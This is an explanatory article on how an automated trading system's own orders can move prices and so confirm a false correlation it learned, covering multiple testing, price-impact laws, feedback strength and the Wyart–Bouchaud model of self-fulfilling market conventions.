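# How an automated trading system's own trades can confirm a false correlation

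## What is the loop, and how does a false correlation enter it?

An automated trading system is a computer program that chooses trades and places the orders without a person approving each one. Some follow rules their designers wrote, while others learn their rules by searching past prices and other records for quantities that tended to move before prices did, then trade on whatever they find. *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms* (Smith, 2019) cites a 2017 estimate that "black-box" programs, whose individual trades nobody reviews or can explain, made nearly a third of all US stock trades.

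Past data contain many accidental patterns. Normally, someone who trades on one loses some money and the pattern disappears, because new prices do not repeat it. But orders move prices. If a program buys whenever a meaningless indicator rises, it will tend to push prices up on those days. The price history it next learns from will then include rises that match the indicator, and these will look like evidence for the pattern even though the program's own buying helped cause them.

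The loop has five steps:

1. The system detects a pattern in past data: when some quantity goes up, the price tends to go up next.
2. It places orders accordingly, buying when the quantity is up and selling when it is down.
3. The orders move the price.
4. The moved price enters the record as ordinary data.
5. The system re-estimates the pattern from a record that now includes its own effects, and returns to placing orders.

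The problem arises in the fourth step and is hard to see there, because a price history records times and prices but not what the price would have been without the system's orders.

### The loop in numbers

Suppose a program trades the shares of one mid-sized company and tracks how many people searched the web for the company's name the day before. That count, measured in standard deviations from its average, is the *signal*, the quantity a system observes to predict the next *return*. A return is the proportional change in price over a stated interval, here one trading day. Traders quote small returns in basis points, which are hundredths of a percent, so a share that goes from $50.00 to $50.10 has returned 20 basis points.

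Suppose that web searches have no bearing on this share price, but that over the past year, by luck, each extra standard deviation of searching went with a return 20 basis points higher the next day. On a morning when the signal is +1, the program forecasts a return of 20 basis points and buys. Its buying leaves the price 10 basis points above where it would otherwise have closed. This difference is the *price impact*, the price change that an order causes. (It has to occur within the day the program is predicting, which is an important condition.) If everyone else's trading would have lowered the price by 3 basis points, the recorded return is +7. On a morning when the signal is −1, the program sells, and the price closes 10 basis points lower than it otherwise would. Over many such days, the effect of everyone else's trading averages out, but the program's effect remains because its trades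 line up with the signal every time.

The next step is *retraining*, which means fitting the model again on newer data. Web searches still have no bearing on the price, but the new fit will find about 10 basis points of extra return for each standard deviation of searching, because the program's own trades put that pattern into the data. The *feedback strength*, written *g*, is the share of the estimated pattern that the system's own actions put into the next data. Here the estimate drops from 20 basis points to 10, so *g* is 0.5. Without any impact from the trades, it would have dropped to roughly zero.

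Two physicists put the same loop into equations. Wyart and Bouchaud, in *Self-referential behaviour, overreaction and conventions in financial markets*, modelled traders who look for a "possibly fictitious" correlation in past prices and trade on what they find. Write *s* for the signal, *r* for the return that follows it and *C* for the traders' current estimate of the correlation. In slightly simplified form:

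> r = g · C · s + noise
>
> new C = α · C + (1 − α) · s · r

The top line covers the orders and their impact. Traders forecast a return of *C* times *s*, trade in proportion to the forecast, and move the price by trading. The bottom line covers the recording and re-estimation. Each new product of signal and return updates the running estimate, and α sets how slowly older days lose weight in it. The factor *g* combines the number of traders who use the signal, how heavily each trades on a given forecast, and how much their orders move the price. The full version has a further term that restrains trading when forecasts get large. The top line has no term for a real effect of the signal on the price, so any relation between them beyond the noise comes from the traders' own orders.

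### How noise produces the pattern

The web-search example began with a piece of luck, but a program that tests many signals needs almost no luck to begin the same way.

A *phantom correlation* is a relation that appears in past data by chance and would not appear in new data if nobody acted on it. The *true correlation*, written *b*, is the relation between signal and return that would exist if nobody traded on it, so for a phantom *b* is zero. The correlation computed from a finite stretch of data is almost never exactly zero, even when *b* is zero. For two unrelated series over *n* days, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*. A trading year has roughly 250 days, and 1/√250 is 0.063, so a worthless signal tested over one year will typically show a correlation of about 0.06, positive or negative, and its size will exceed 0.12 about one time in twenty.

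One in twenty is also the usual threshold for statistical significance. CFA Institute's *How data can lead investment managers astray* (2024) points out that if you test 100 unrelated variables, about five will look significant. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons, or multiple testing, problem. A trading system usually makes it worse because it keeps the best of the five rather than picking one at random.

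For *K* independent worthless signals, the largest correlation, measured in standard deviations and ignoring its sign, grows roughly as √(2 ln 2*K*). The formula uses 2*K* rather than *K* because a strong negative correlation is just as tradable as a positive one. With 1,000 signals it gives √(2 × 7.60), or about 3.9. That is somewhat high for a search of this size, and the standard finite-sample correction lowers it to about 3.46. One standard deviation is 0.063, so the best of 1,000 worthless signals has a correlation of about 0.22 with the next day's return. If the share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, a correlation of 0.2 amounts to 20 basis points for each standard deviation of the signal, which is the size of the pattern in the web-search example. The program in that example had tried a thousand signals, so finding a pattern that large was ordinary luck.

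Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, ran such searches on synthetic markets whose returns were pure noise, so no strategy could predict them. Each search used a simulated history of 2,520 trading days, about ten years. It tried *K* random strategies on one part of the data, kept the one with the most extreme result, and scored it on a separate, later part. The score is the strategy's average profit or loss divided by its standard error, again ignoring the sign. Nikolopoulos repeated this 1,000 times for each value of *K*. The correlations in the table are not in the paper; they come from dividing the best score by √250.

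| Strategies tried | Best score in the data searched | Equivalent correlation over 250 days | Same strategy's score on later data | Winner looks significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 100% |

The simulated score of 3.48 is very close to the theoretical 3.46. On later data the winner's score falls to about 0.80, the average absolute score of any fixed strategy with no predictive power, so the search found nothing predictive. A longer history makes the false correlation smaller but no less significant by the usual test. Over 2,520 days, a score of 3.48 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.07.

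Real searches are rarely a thousand independent tries, and near-duplicates raise the best score less than independent strategies do. When Nikolopoulos built 500 strategies out of ten groups of clones, the best score averaged 1.90, the same as for ten independent strategies. Tuning many variants of a single model therefore inflates the best score less, but the result can still mislead. Four hundred settings of XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, counted as only about three independent tries on Nikolopoulos's measure of redundancy. Yet the best setting averaged 2.56 on pure noise and looked significant in 88% of the simulations. Trading rules can inflate the best score somewhat further. A thousand nearly duplicate forecasts gave a best score of 1.82 when the system traded in proportion to every forecast, and 2.63 when it traded only on forecasts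 beyond a high fixed threshold. Rules with thresholds trigger trades on different days even when the forecasts move together.

The paper's simulations are solid within their limits, but its evidence from real market data is thinner. A deep-learning model for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index showed no edge after 2015 over simply holding the fund (0.39% a year, well within chance). But a model that picked among stock portfolios kept most of its strength after adjustment for known sources of risk, and a volatility forecast scored practically the same under lax and strict testing. Nikolopoulos concludes that many apparent findings are artefacts of method, but three cases with one clear failure are not enough to support that. The arithmetic of multiple testing shows how large a false pattern can appear, but not what fraction of the patterns that funds actually trade are false.

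### Overfitting, amplification and the loop

So far this is a familiar problem under a familiar name. *Overfitting* is what happens when a model fits the accidents of the data used to build it, and then predicts well on those data and badly on any others. Smith gives a vivid case. He generated 100 random variables, tried 9,900 two-variable models of the next day's S&P 500 level in 2016, and kept the best, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the actual index. In 2017 the same model's correlation was −0.54. (Index levels drift, and drifting series line up by accident far more easily than daily returns do. That is presumably why the average model in this test reached 0.73 in 2016, and why these numbers dwarf the 0.22 above.)

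The standard remedy is to test the model on data that wasn't used to build it. This is a good test, but a long enough search can still find false models that pass it. Of the 129 models that exceeded 0.90 in 2016, Smith found six that did even better in 2017 by luck alone.

The test relies on new prices being independent of the model, and the loop removes that independence. Smith's best model could fail in 2017 because it had no influence on the S&P 500 that year. If a very large fund had traded on those two random variables throughout 2017, its trades would have partly determined the year's prices, and a good score would have meant much less.

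Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, distinguishes a model's error on *passive data*, recorded while the model was not acting, from its error once it trades. In the simplest version, the next price change equals whatever history predicts, plus a coefficient β times the system's action, plus noise. In passive data the action is always zero, so the β term drops out and every value of β fits the data equally well, even though each value implies a different error in live use. More passive data will reduce ordinary overfitting but not this problem. Schmitt does not claim that the feedback is always large, and proves that the two errors must be close if a system's trades are small relative to what moves the price. An elaborate model with little money behind it may therefore be safer in this respect than a crude one that controls a lot of capital.

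The loop also differs from the amplification of a real pattern. Suppose, in the web-search example with *g* still at 0.5, that each standard deviation of searching really does precede a return of 5 basis points. A program that estimates 10 will add 5 of its own to the true 5, and retraining will give 10 again. The estimate is twice the true effect, but the effect is real. If the program stopped trading, the 5 basis points would remain, whereas nothing would remain of a false correlation. While the program keeps trading, the price history alone cannot distinguish the two cases. No one observes *b* directly; as *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (2012) points out, traders try to learn the correlation from past history when its true value "might actually be zero".

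### Merton, Soros and the machine

The idea that a false belief can produce its own evidence is much older than automated trading. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, defining such a prophecy as a false definition of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the false definition come true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

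Merton's example of trade unions is closer to the loop than his famous bank example, because a bank fails only once, while the unionists kept observing the results of their own policy year after year. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. After the First World War, thousands of these workers were unemployed and shut out of the unions, so they had little choice but to take jobs with employers whose staff were on strike. The unionists took this as proof that they had been right. Merton's evidence that the exclusion came first was that Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had admitted Black workers. He called this kind of persistent false confirmation a "reign of error". In a footnote, he also mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour in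 a way that makes it fail, but he didn't pursue it. A study of trading has to consider both cases, because trades can erase a pattern as well as confirm it.

George Soros, the fund manager, brought the idea into finance as "reflexivity", starting with his 1987 book *The Alchemy of Finance*. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) restates it as two propositions: people's overall views of a situation they take part in are always biased or inconsistent, and those views change the situation through what people do. Thinking therefore serves both to understand the world and to influence it. When it does both at once, the facts are no longer an independent check on a statement, because the statement may have helped produce them. This fairly describes what goes wrong when prices moved by a system's own trades enter the record as ordinary data. Soros doesn't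 claim to have originated the idea, and credits Merton, Keynes and Popper, among others. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) traces several rediscoveries under names such as "Oedipus effect" and "bootstrapped induction". Computer scientists now use the name *performative prediction* for the study of predictions that change the outcomes they predict once someone acts on them.

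The loop needs an estimate, an order and a price that moves, but it does not need anybody to hold a belief. In the equations above, *C* is a running average. Merton called the self-fulfilling prophecy peculiar to human affairs (predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit), and Soros limits reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants". Learning machines make that limit look too narrow. The market around the machine is full of people, as Soros could point out, but the arithmetic does not depend on them.

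Automation mostly adds volume and routine. Unlike a depositor who hears one rumour, a program can test a thousand signals in seconds and keep the one that fits best, so it is nearly certain to start with a pattern that looks worth trading, even when nothing real is there to find. It can then retrain on a schedule, using the prices its own trades have moved. The effect can also spread beyond one firm. Schmitt notes that a widely copied signal changes the prices on which future models train.

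A program cannot tell a sensible pattern from a silly one, as Smith argues, but people are probably worse at this than he assumes. He says that if his two best predictors had been the daily temperatures in a small town in Australia and another in Montana, a person would have dismissed them and the program would have traded on them. But Wyart and Bouchaud observe that people often invent a plausible story for a supposed pattern, which then convinces more traders to act on it. CFA Institute retells an anecdote from the data scientist John Elder about a friend who, as a student, showed a head doctor a series of graphs on the heart strength of sick children. The doctor eagerly interpreted each one. Then the student realised that he had been projecting them backwards, so every relationship was the reverse of what it had seemed. He apologised and flipped the first graph over, and the doctor said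 that this made sense too. A human reviewer would very likely reject the temperatures, but would probably accept the web searches.

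## When do a system's trades confirm the pattern, and when do they erase it?

In the web-search example, the false pattern survived retraining because the program's buying moved the price on the same day whose return the program was trying to predict. If the program had bought the evening before, or had learned from its profits instead of recorded prices, its trades could have counted against the pattern.

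### One trade, three returns

In this invented example, there are no fees and nobody else's trading moves the price. A share trades at $100.00 when a meaningless signal turns positive. A program buys in small pieces for half an hour, lifting the price to $100.20 and paying $100.10 on average. After it stops buying, the price slips back to $100.10 over the next few hours. The program then sells everything at an average of $100.00, pushing the price down to $99.90.

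| Return | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price change from the signal to the end of the order | $100.00 | $100.20 | +20 basis points |
| Mark-to-market profit at the end of the order | $100.10 (average cost) | $100.20 (current price) | +10 basis points |
| Completed profit after the sale | $100.10 (average cost) | $100.00 (average sale price) | −10 basis points |

A forecaster trained on recorded prices uses the first row, where the signal came before a rise of 20 basis points, so retraining will preserve the pattern. A learner trained on the profit from completed trades uses the last row, where following the signal lost 10 basis points. After enough such trades, it will stop following the signal. The loss would disappear only if other traders bought before the system sold and raised the price by at least 10 basis points.

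The start of the interval matters as much as the end. A forecaster that scores only the price change after its order is complete will record the drop from $100.20 to $100.10. It will then learn from the effect of its own buying that the signal predicts a fall.

The middle row is the easiest to misread. *Mark-to-market profit* is profit on a position still held, valued at the current price rather than the price a sale would fetch. This is standard accounting practice, but only a very small sale would get the current price. Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012) call the result an "illusion of profit" in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*. Borrowing makes it worse, because a fund's buying raises the value of the shares it already holds. Its debts then look smaller relative to its assets, so it appears to have room to borrow and buy more. In their model, a fund whose assets are nine times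 its own capital will probably go bankrupt trying to sell if the sale would lower the price by more than about 17%. They don't expect this with heavily traded shares, but they think it could happen at surprisingly low levels of borrowing in thinner markets, such as credit default swaps (insurance contracts against a borrower's default).

### How far an order moves the price

Traders who want a large position split it into many small orders, because few shares are on offer at any one moment. Researchers have measured the combined effect of such split orders for several decades, and most of them find the same *square-root law*:

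> I = Y · σ · √(Q / V)

Here *I* is the price impact when the last piece of the order trades, σ is the share's daily volatility (the typical size of its daily price change), *Q* is the number of shares in the whole order and *V* is the total number traded in a day. *Y* is a constant, usually between 0.5 and 1. If σ is 1% and *Y* is 1, buying 4% of the day's volume moves the price by 20 basis points, as in the invented example. Buying 1% of the volume moves it by 10 basis points, so an order a quarter of the size has half the impact.

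The best evidence for the square-root law comes from Tokyo. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records that identify the trading account behind every order on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent relating price impact to order size in 2,299 cases, counting a stock twice if it traded both before and after a change of trading system in 2015. The average was 0.489. Their method also gave 0.489 on simulated prices with an exponent of exactly 0.5, so the shortfall appears to come from the method. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports that a square root also fits 178 trading days of Apple shares better than a straight line or a logarithm. This evidence is weaker because the study covers one company and reconstructs the large orders from anonymous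 records.

Under this law, as a system unlearns a false pattern, its own trades supply a growing share of what remains. In the web-search example, the first order moved the price by 10 basis points. Retraining then halved the forecast to 10 basis points, which halved the next order. But half the order has about 70% of the impact, so the price moved by 7 basis points instead of 5, and *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.7. The share can't keep rising this way as orders shrink. Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019), in *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, found that impact becomes closer to proportional to order size for orders below about 0.1% of the day's volume.

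Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, argues that an order based on no information moves the price as much, on average, as one based on good information. Electronic markets are anonymous, so other traders can't tell the two apart when they arrive and must, on average, react to both in the same way. Bouchaud is replying to economists who think that orders mostly don't push prices, and that buying correlates with rising prices because informed traders buy shares that were about to rise anyway. If they are right, a program trading on a false correlation would have little effect, at least beyond the very short term, and the loop would barely start.

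Maitrier, Loeper and Bouchaud (2025), in *Generating realistic metaorders from public data*, took real trades, assigned them at random to imaginary traders, and treated each imaginary trader's run of purchases or sales as one large order. Nobody had placed these large orders, yet their impact followed the square-root law, with *Y* near 0.5. This is good evidence that the identity of the trader doesn't matter, and *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the Tokyo records. The experiment doesn't quite prove that worthless orders move prices, because the imaginary orders consisted of real trades, some of which may have been well informed. A cleaner test would place real orders at random.

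### How fast the price falls back

After the last piece trades, the impact fades, quickly at first and then slowly. Maitrier and colleagues fit the decay with a formula in which *z* is the time since the order began, divided by the time it took to fill:

> share of peak impact remaining = z^0.8 − (z − 1)^0.8

For an order that took half an hour, the formula gives 74% after another half-hour, 67% after an hour and 50% after five hours. The fall to $100.10 in the invented example would therefore take most of a trading day.

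Researchers disagree about how much of an order's price impact lasts after the trading ends. Bucci and colleagues studied about 8 million large orders that US institutions placed between 2007 and 2010. On average, about two-thirds of the peak impact remained at the close of the same day. Their preferred long-run estimate is about a third, reached after some 50 days, but by then ordinary market movements are much larger than the effect, and another curve fitted to the same data falls to zero. *Exactly solvable model for the diffusive price-dynamics paradox* (2026) also assumes a permanent share of about a third, based on earlier measurements. The lower figures probably apply to trades on a false correlation, because any lasting impact may reflect real information behind the average order. Bucci and colleagues mention earlier work by Gomes and Waelbroeck in which the impact of uninformed trades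 seemed to disappear entirely.

*Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (Brokmann, Sérié and colleagues, 2014) shows how a trader can miss the decay of its own price impact. The paper uses 1.6 million orders that the researchers' own firm, Capital Fund Management, placed between 2011 and 2013. For several days after each order, prices in the raw data stayed close to the average price the fund had paid, as if the impact were permanent. But the fund usually kept trading in the same direction on the following days. Once the researchers removed the effect of those later trades, and of the fund's genuine ability to predict returns, the impact of a single order fell to almost nothing in about ten days. A forecaster that scored ten-day returns on the raw data would have found lasting price rises, which were mainly due to the fund's continued buying.

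The same thing happens across the market. Bouchaud points out that a purchase makes further purchases more likely for days afterwards, because many traders split their orders. New buying therefore offsets some of the decay in the impact of earlier buying, and prices revert less than one might expect. This explanation may be incomplete. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) calculates that impact decay should still make prices revert substantially over short and medium periods, and no theory yet fits all the evidence.

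With these results it is possible to say how much help from other buyers a false pattern needs. The invented example put the average cost halfway between the starting price and the peak. Under the square-root law, the first pieces of an order move the price most, and Caccioli and colleagues show that the average cost is then two-thirds of the way up. Let *f* be the share of the impact *I* that remains when the program starts to sell. The program paid two-thirds of *I* above the original price. It sells from a price that is *f* times *I* above the original, and its own selling costs it another two-thirds of *I*. So:

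> completed profit = (f − 4/3) · I

With an impact of 20 basis points and half of it remaining, the program loses about 17 basis points, compared with 10 in the invented example. If the impact never faded, the program would still lose about 7. Both figures treat the sale as a new order of the same size. Trading on a false correlation therefore can't make a profit through its own price impact alone, however slowly that impact fades. Other people have to make up the difference, and the longer the program waits to sell, the more they have to make up.

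A program that practises in a simulated market may never encounter most of this loss. *LOB-Impact Benchmark* (Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of inserting large orders into five neural networks that generate artificial market activity, using five US stocks. The orders moved the price in all 25 combinations of network and stock, but the paper reports no observable decay afterwards. It tentatively attributes this to the short history that the networks can take into account. The exponents were also too high, between 0.63 and 1.21 instead of 0.5. An exponent above 1 with no decay is particularly bad, because a program could then buy, sell and make a small profit from its own impact alone, and so learn a strategy that loses money in a real market.

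### Why trading tends to erase a pattern

So far the program has had the signal to itself. The standard argument that trading destroys patterns begins when other people find it too.

Suppose that web searches really precede a rise of 20 basis points the next day. A trader who knows this buys the evening before, which pushes up the price from which the next day's return is measured and leaves less of a rise for the day itself. A competitor who wants a better price has to buy earlier still. Investors loosely call this *arbitrage*, meaning trading on a predictable price change until the remaining gain no longer covers the cost and risk. The next time someone tests the pattern, the recorded correlation is much smaller, although the true correlation *b* is unchanged.

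When the correlation is false, there is no real rise for early buying to bring forward. The buying raises the starting price, its impact fades during the scored day, and the data show a small fall where the pattern predicted a rise. This kind of feedback can also make a system swing back and forth. In the model in *Penalize the Common Trade* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026), a good return attracts shared buying, which lowers the next return.

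The best-known evidence is about published research. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) took 97 variables that academic papers had linked to later stock returns and measured the return on a portfolio built to exploit each one. They compared three periods: the years the original paper studied, the years from then until publication, and the years after publication. Returns were 26% lower in the second period than in the first, and 58% lower in the third than in the first.

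They treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, because luck in the original sample cannot carry over to new data. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it. Consistent with this, returns fell most after publication for the predictors that had the highest original returns, and the remaining returns were larger in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, where arbitrage is harder.

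If all 97 predictors had been false patterns that nobody traded on, they would have lost about 100% of their returns in the middle period, so at least some of them probably captured something real. Others may have been pure luck and lost everything, with the average raised by predictors that lost very little. The subtraction also separates luck from trading less reliably than it seems to. *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, a re-examination posted by Capital Fund Management, measured how far each predictor's return relative to its risk fell after the original sample. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation, and each later year added five percentage points to the fall. Later predictors may have faced more arbitrage money, but they may also have come from longer searches, in which luck plays a bigger part. The effect of publication year could reflect either. The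 other important variables in the study relate directly to overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the predictor. Trading on published research probably weakened these patterns, but 32% could easily overstate how much.

### When the better forecast does worse

Crowding can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Schmitt proves this for a signal that really does predict the next price change. One forecaster predicts the full change. A cautious one predicts only a fraction *c* of it. Each trades in proportion to its own forecast, and the trades push the outcome away from the prediction, so *g* is negative. Leaving out the noise that affects both equally, the squared errors are:

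> on passive data: (1 − c)²
>
> once the forecaster trades: (1 − c · (1 − g))²

The full forecaster has a *c* of 1, so its error on passive data is zero and no rival can beat it. Once it trades, its error becomes *g*². It does worse than the cautious forecaster whenever:

> −g > (1 − c) / (1 + c)

If the cautious forecaster predicts a quarter of the change, the ranking reverses when *g* falls below −0.6. At −0.8, the full forecaster's error is 0.64 and the cautious one's is 0.30, whereas on passive data they were 0 and 0.56. The full forecaster makes larger trades, so it removes more of the change it predicted. Each error is calculated as if only that forecaster were trading, so the theorem compares two policies rather than two predictions of the same prices.

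Schmitt presents the theorem as a stylised account of what happened to published predictors and doesn't estimate *g* for any market. McLean and Pontiff's averages allow a rough guess. If 74% of the original return was real and trading removed 32 percentage points, then trading removed about 43% of the real pattern, so *g* is about −0.43. That isn't negative enough for the quarter-sized forecast to win, but a forecast of half the change would win, because its threshold is −0.33. If luck explains part of the 32 points, *g* is closer to zero and even that reversal becomes doubtful.

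When *g* is positive, the same algebra can make exaggeration look like skill. At +0.5, as in the web-search example, a forecaster that predicts twice the true change has no error beyond the noise, so a more cautious one looks less accurate. Schmitt's theorem covers only crowding that works against the forecast, so it doesn't show that cautious models generally do better in live trading.

### Why informed traders may join the trend

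The arbitrage argument assumes that people who recognise a false pattern will trade against it. *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, 1990) showed that they may do better by buying before the traders who follow the pattern do.

The model has three main groups. Speculators receive early information about what a share is worth. Trend followers buy after the price has risen. Value investors buy when the share is cheap and sell when it is expensive. Suppose good news worth $10 a share is on its way. Without speculators, the price stays the same until the news becomes public and then rises by exactly $10, because the trend followers have had no earlier rise to follow.

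If there are speculators with reliable early information, they buy before the announcement, and they buy more than the news justifies because they know that the trend followers will come in after them. The price rises by:

> $10 × k / (k − m)

Here *k* measures how strongly the others trade against a price that differs from the share's value, and *m* measures how strongly the trend followers buy after a rise. If *m* is half of *k*, news worth $10 lifts the price by $20, and better-informed trading has made the price less accurate. The speculators sell to the trend followers near the top, and the price eventually returns to the correct level.

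That version starts from real news, but in another the early information is sometimes wrong, which is closer to a phantom correlation. The speculators' purchases still raise the price. When the news turns out to be empty, the trend followers buy anyway, because they respond to the earlier rise, not to the news. If *m* is half of *k*, half of the unjustified rise remains at that point. De Long and colleagues also mention Soros's description of buying into booms that he expected less-informed investors to prolong.

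A program that retrains on recent prices behaves much like one of these trend followers, because a price rise that matches its signal makes it buy more next time. A competitor who notices this can either trade against the program and wait for the price to fall back, or buy just before the program does and then sell to it. Waiting is risky when the program has a lot of money and is still buying.

The model doesn't show how often this happens, and it assumes that trend followers are weaker than the investors who trade on value. (If *m* reached *k*, the formula would have no finite answer.) McLean and Pontiff's results suggest that erasure is more common for patterns that become public and stay public for years. But a false pattern needs later buyers only while someone is holding the position, and trend followers can provide them. So can the fund's own clients, if they invest more after seeing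 its mark-to-market profits. When the buying stops, whoever still holds the shares takes the loss.

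## How strong must the feedback be for a false correlation to last?

In the web-search example, *g* started at 0.5, and the first retraining halved the program's estimate of the false correlation. If *g* were above 1, the trades would produce a stronger correlation than the program had estimated, and the estimate would grow. Wyart and Bouchaud work out what happens above and below this natural dividing line of 1 when prices are noisy and traders have limited money.

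### From two equations to one

The traders in the model trade on *C*, their running estimate of the relation between the signal *s* and the next return. Each day in that estimate counts α times as much as the day after it, so their memory, *T*, is about 1/(1 − α) days. An α of 0.99 means a memory of about 100 days. When a forecast gets large, they limit the size of their trades because they run short of money, worry about the risk or can't borrow more. Everyone else trades at random, and the signal has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

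The simplified equations given earlier left out this restraint and any true correlation *b*. With both included, and *h* for the strength of the restraint:

> r = b · s + g · C · s − h · C³ · s³ + noise
>
> new C = α · C + (1 − α) · s · r

To see where the estimate is heading, substitute the top line into the bottom one and average over many days. The noise averages out because it has no relation to the signal. The square of *s* averages 1, and its fourth power averages 3 if the signal follows a normal distribution (more if extreme values are common). This leaves:

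> average change in C = (1 − α) · [b − (1 − g) · C − 3h · C³]

Now suppose the correlation is false, so *b* is zero. If *g* is below 1, the bracket is negative when *C* is positive and positive when *C* is negative, so the estimate always drifts back to zero. If *g* is above 1, a small estimate drifts away from zero instead. It grows until the restraint stops it, at either plus or minus:

> C* = √((g − 1) / 3h)

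Physicists like to draw this as a landscape whose slope gives the drift at each point:

> V(C) = ½(1 − g) · C² + ¾h · C⁴ − b · C

The estimate behaves like a ball that rolls downhill while random returns push it around. For a false correlation with *g* below 1, the only valley has its lowest point at zero. As *g* passes 1, that point becomes the top of a hump, and a new valley forms on each side, at C* and −C*. The same formula describes phase transitions in physics, such as iron becoming magnetic as it cools. Wyart and Bouchaud call each of the two valleys a "convention", a term they take from Keynes and the economist André Orléan. A convention is a shared belief about how to read a signal, and it holds because enough people act on it.

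### Below 1: exaggeration and slow forgetting

When *g* is below 1, traders' estimate of a worthless signal's correlation never settles at a false value. They still overestimate a true correlation *b*, with the estimate settling at about b/(1 − g), where the drift is zero. They also take longer to forget a correlation that arose by chance, which fades over T/(1 − g) days instead of *T* because their trades keep reinforcing it.

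The table assumes a memory of 100 days, and "fades" means shrinks to about 37% of the starting size. The last column shows the typical size of the estimate for a worthless signal, ignoring the restraint.

| Feedback strength *g* | A true correlation appears | A chance correlation fades over | Typical chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at its true size | 100 days | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 times too large | 200 days | 0.10 |
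| 0.9 | 10 times too large | 1,000 days | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 20 times too large | 2,000 days | 0.32 |

At 0.9, a false correlation lasts for about four trading years. On a share with a daily volatility of 1%, a correlation of 0.22 amounts to 22 basis points for each standard deviation of the signal. In the web-search example, the program had to search a thousand signals to find a false pattern that large, but here a single worthless signal will typically show one. A signal with a true effect of 2 basis points will show about 20, so the traders can't tell the real signal from the worthless one by the size of the estimate. Waiting a year doesn't help much, because the false estimate will still be nearly 80% of its original size.

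A false correlation can therefore do a lot of damage well before *g* reaches 1. A fund that runs a strategy for three or four years before reviewing it would see little difference between a pattern that fades over 1,000 days and one that never fades.

### Above 1: a correlation with no cause

Above 1, the traders don't even need a lucky year to start from. Any small accident tips the estimate to one side, and it then climbs to C* or falls to −C*. Wyart and Bouchaud simulated the market with the previous price change as the signal. With *g* at 0.9, the estimates clustered around zero, while at 1.3 they formed two separate clusters, one positive and one negative. (The exact threshold is slightly above 1, because the signal itself varies in size. With a memory of 100 days it is about 1.04.)

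Every so often, a long run of contrary luck pushes the estimate over the hump, and the correlation changes sign. The traders then believe the opposite of what they believed before, and their trades confirm that instead. The time between these flips is roughly:

> flip time ≈ T / (g − 1) · exp(T · (g − 1) · C*² / 2)

The exponential can make this time very long. With *g* at 1.2, C* at 0.5 and a memory of 100 days, the formula gives about 24 years. Doubling the memory raises this to about 590 years. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out a constant factor. It also assumes normally distributed noise, and extreme days would make flips more frequent. A longer memory makes the false belief last longer here, although using more data normally helps prevent false patterns.

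But a C* of 0.5 is implausibly large. It would mean that one signal explained about a fifth of the share's daily variance, which is too much to go unnoticed. With a more believable C* of 0.2 and the same 100-day memory, the exponent is only 0.4. The hump is then too low to hold the estimate on one side, and the formula no longer applies. For a correlation of 0.2 to be hard to dislodge, the traders would need a memory of about 1,000 days. So even when the feedback passes the threshold, a particular false belief will last for decades only if it is strong or the traders have long memories.

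When the feedback strength is above 1, traders can infer almost nothing about a correlation's cause from its size. Suppose the signal has a true effect of 1 basis point on a share with 1% daily volatility. With C* at 0.5 and a memory of 100 days, traders will estimate an effect of around 50 basis points, and the landscape formula implies that they will get the sign right about 88% of the time. In the other 12% of cases, they will trade heavily in the wrong direction on a relation that really exists.

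### Are a hundred traders enough?

The most striking claim in the paper is about how few traders it takes to reach the threshold. Suppose that *N* traders follow the signal and *N₀* others trade at random, all in similar sizes. The random traders' orders mostly cancel out. Among 10,000 people who each flip a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the typical surplus on one side is about √10,000, or 100 people. The pattern-seekers all trade in the same direction, so their orders don't cancel. If each of them trades a normal amount when the forecast is as large as a normal day's price move, then:

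> g ≈ N / √N₀

A hundred pattern-seekers are therefore enough to bring a market of 10,000 others to the threshold. In a market of a million, 1,000 would be enough, which is only 0.1% of the traders. The size of a typical order and the depth of the market cancel out of the formula because they affect both groups equally. One fund that trades a hundred times the normal amount has the same effect as a hundred separate pattern-seekers.

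This is probably too pessimistic, mainly because other traders are not independent; for instance, they read the same news. If the orders of any two of the 10,000 traders had a correlation of 0.01, the group's typical surplus would be about 1,000 people's worth of orders instead of 100. About 1,000 pattern-seekers would then be needed, a tenth of the number of other traders.

The traders must also follow the same signal. A hundred traders spread evenly over ten unrelated signals produce a *g* of only 0.1 for each. They may well converge, because programs that search the same price history with similar methods will often find the same best signal. Wyart and Bouchaud suggest that success would concentrate them further, because more followers confirm a signal more strongly and increase its apparent profits. *g* would then rise for a few popular signals and fall for the rest, but their model keeps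 *g* fixed.

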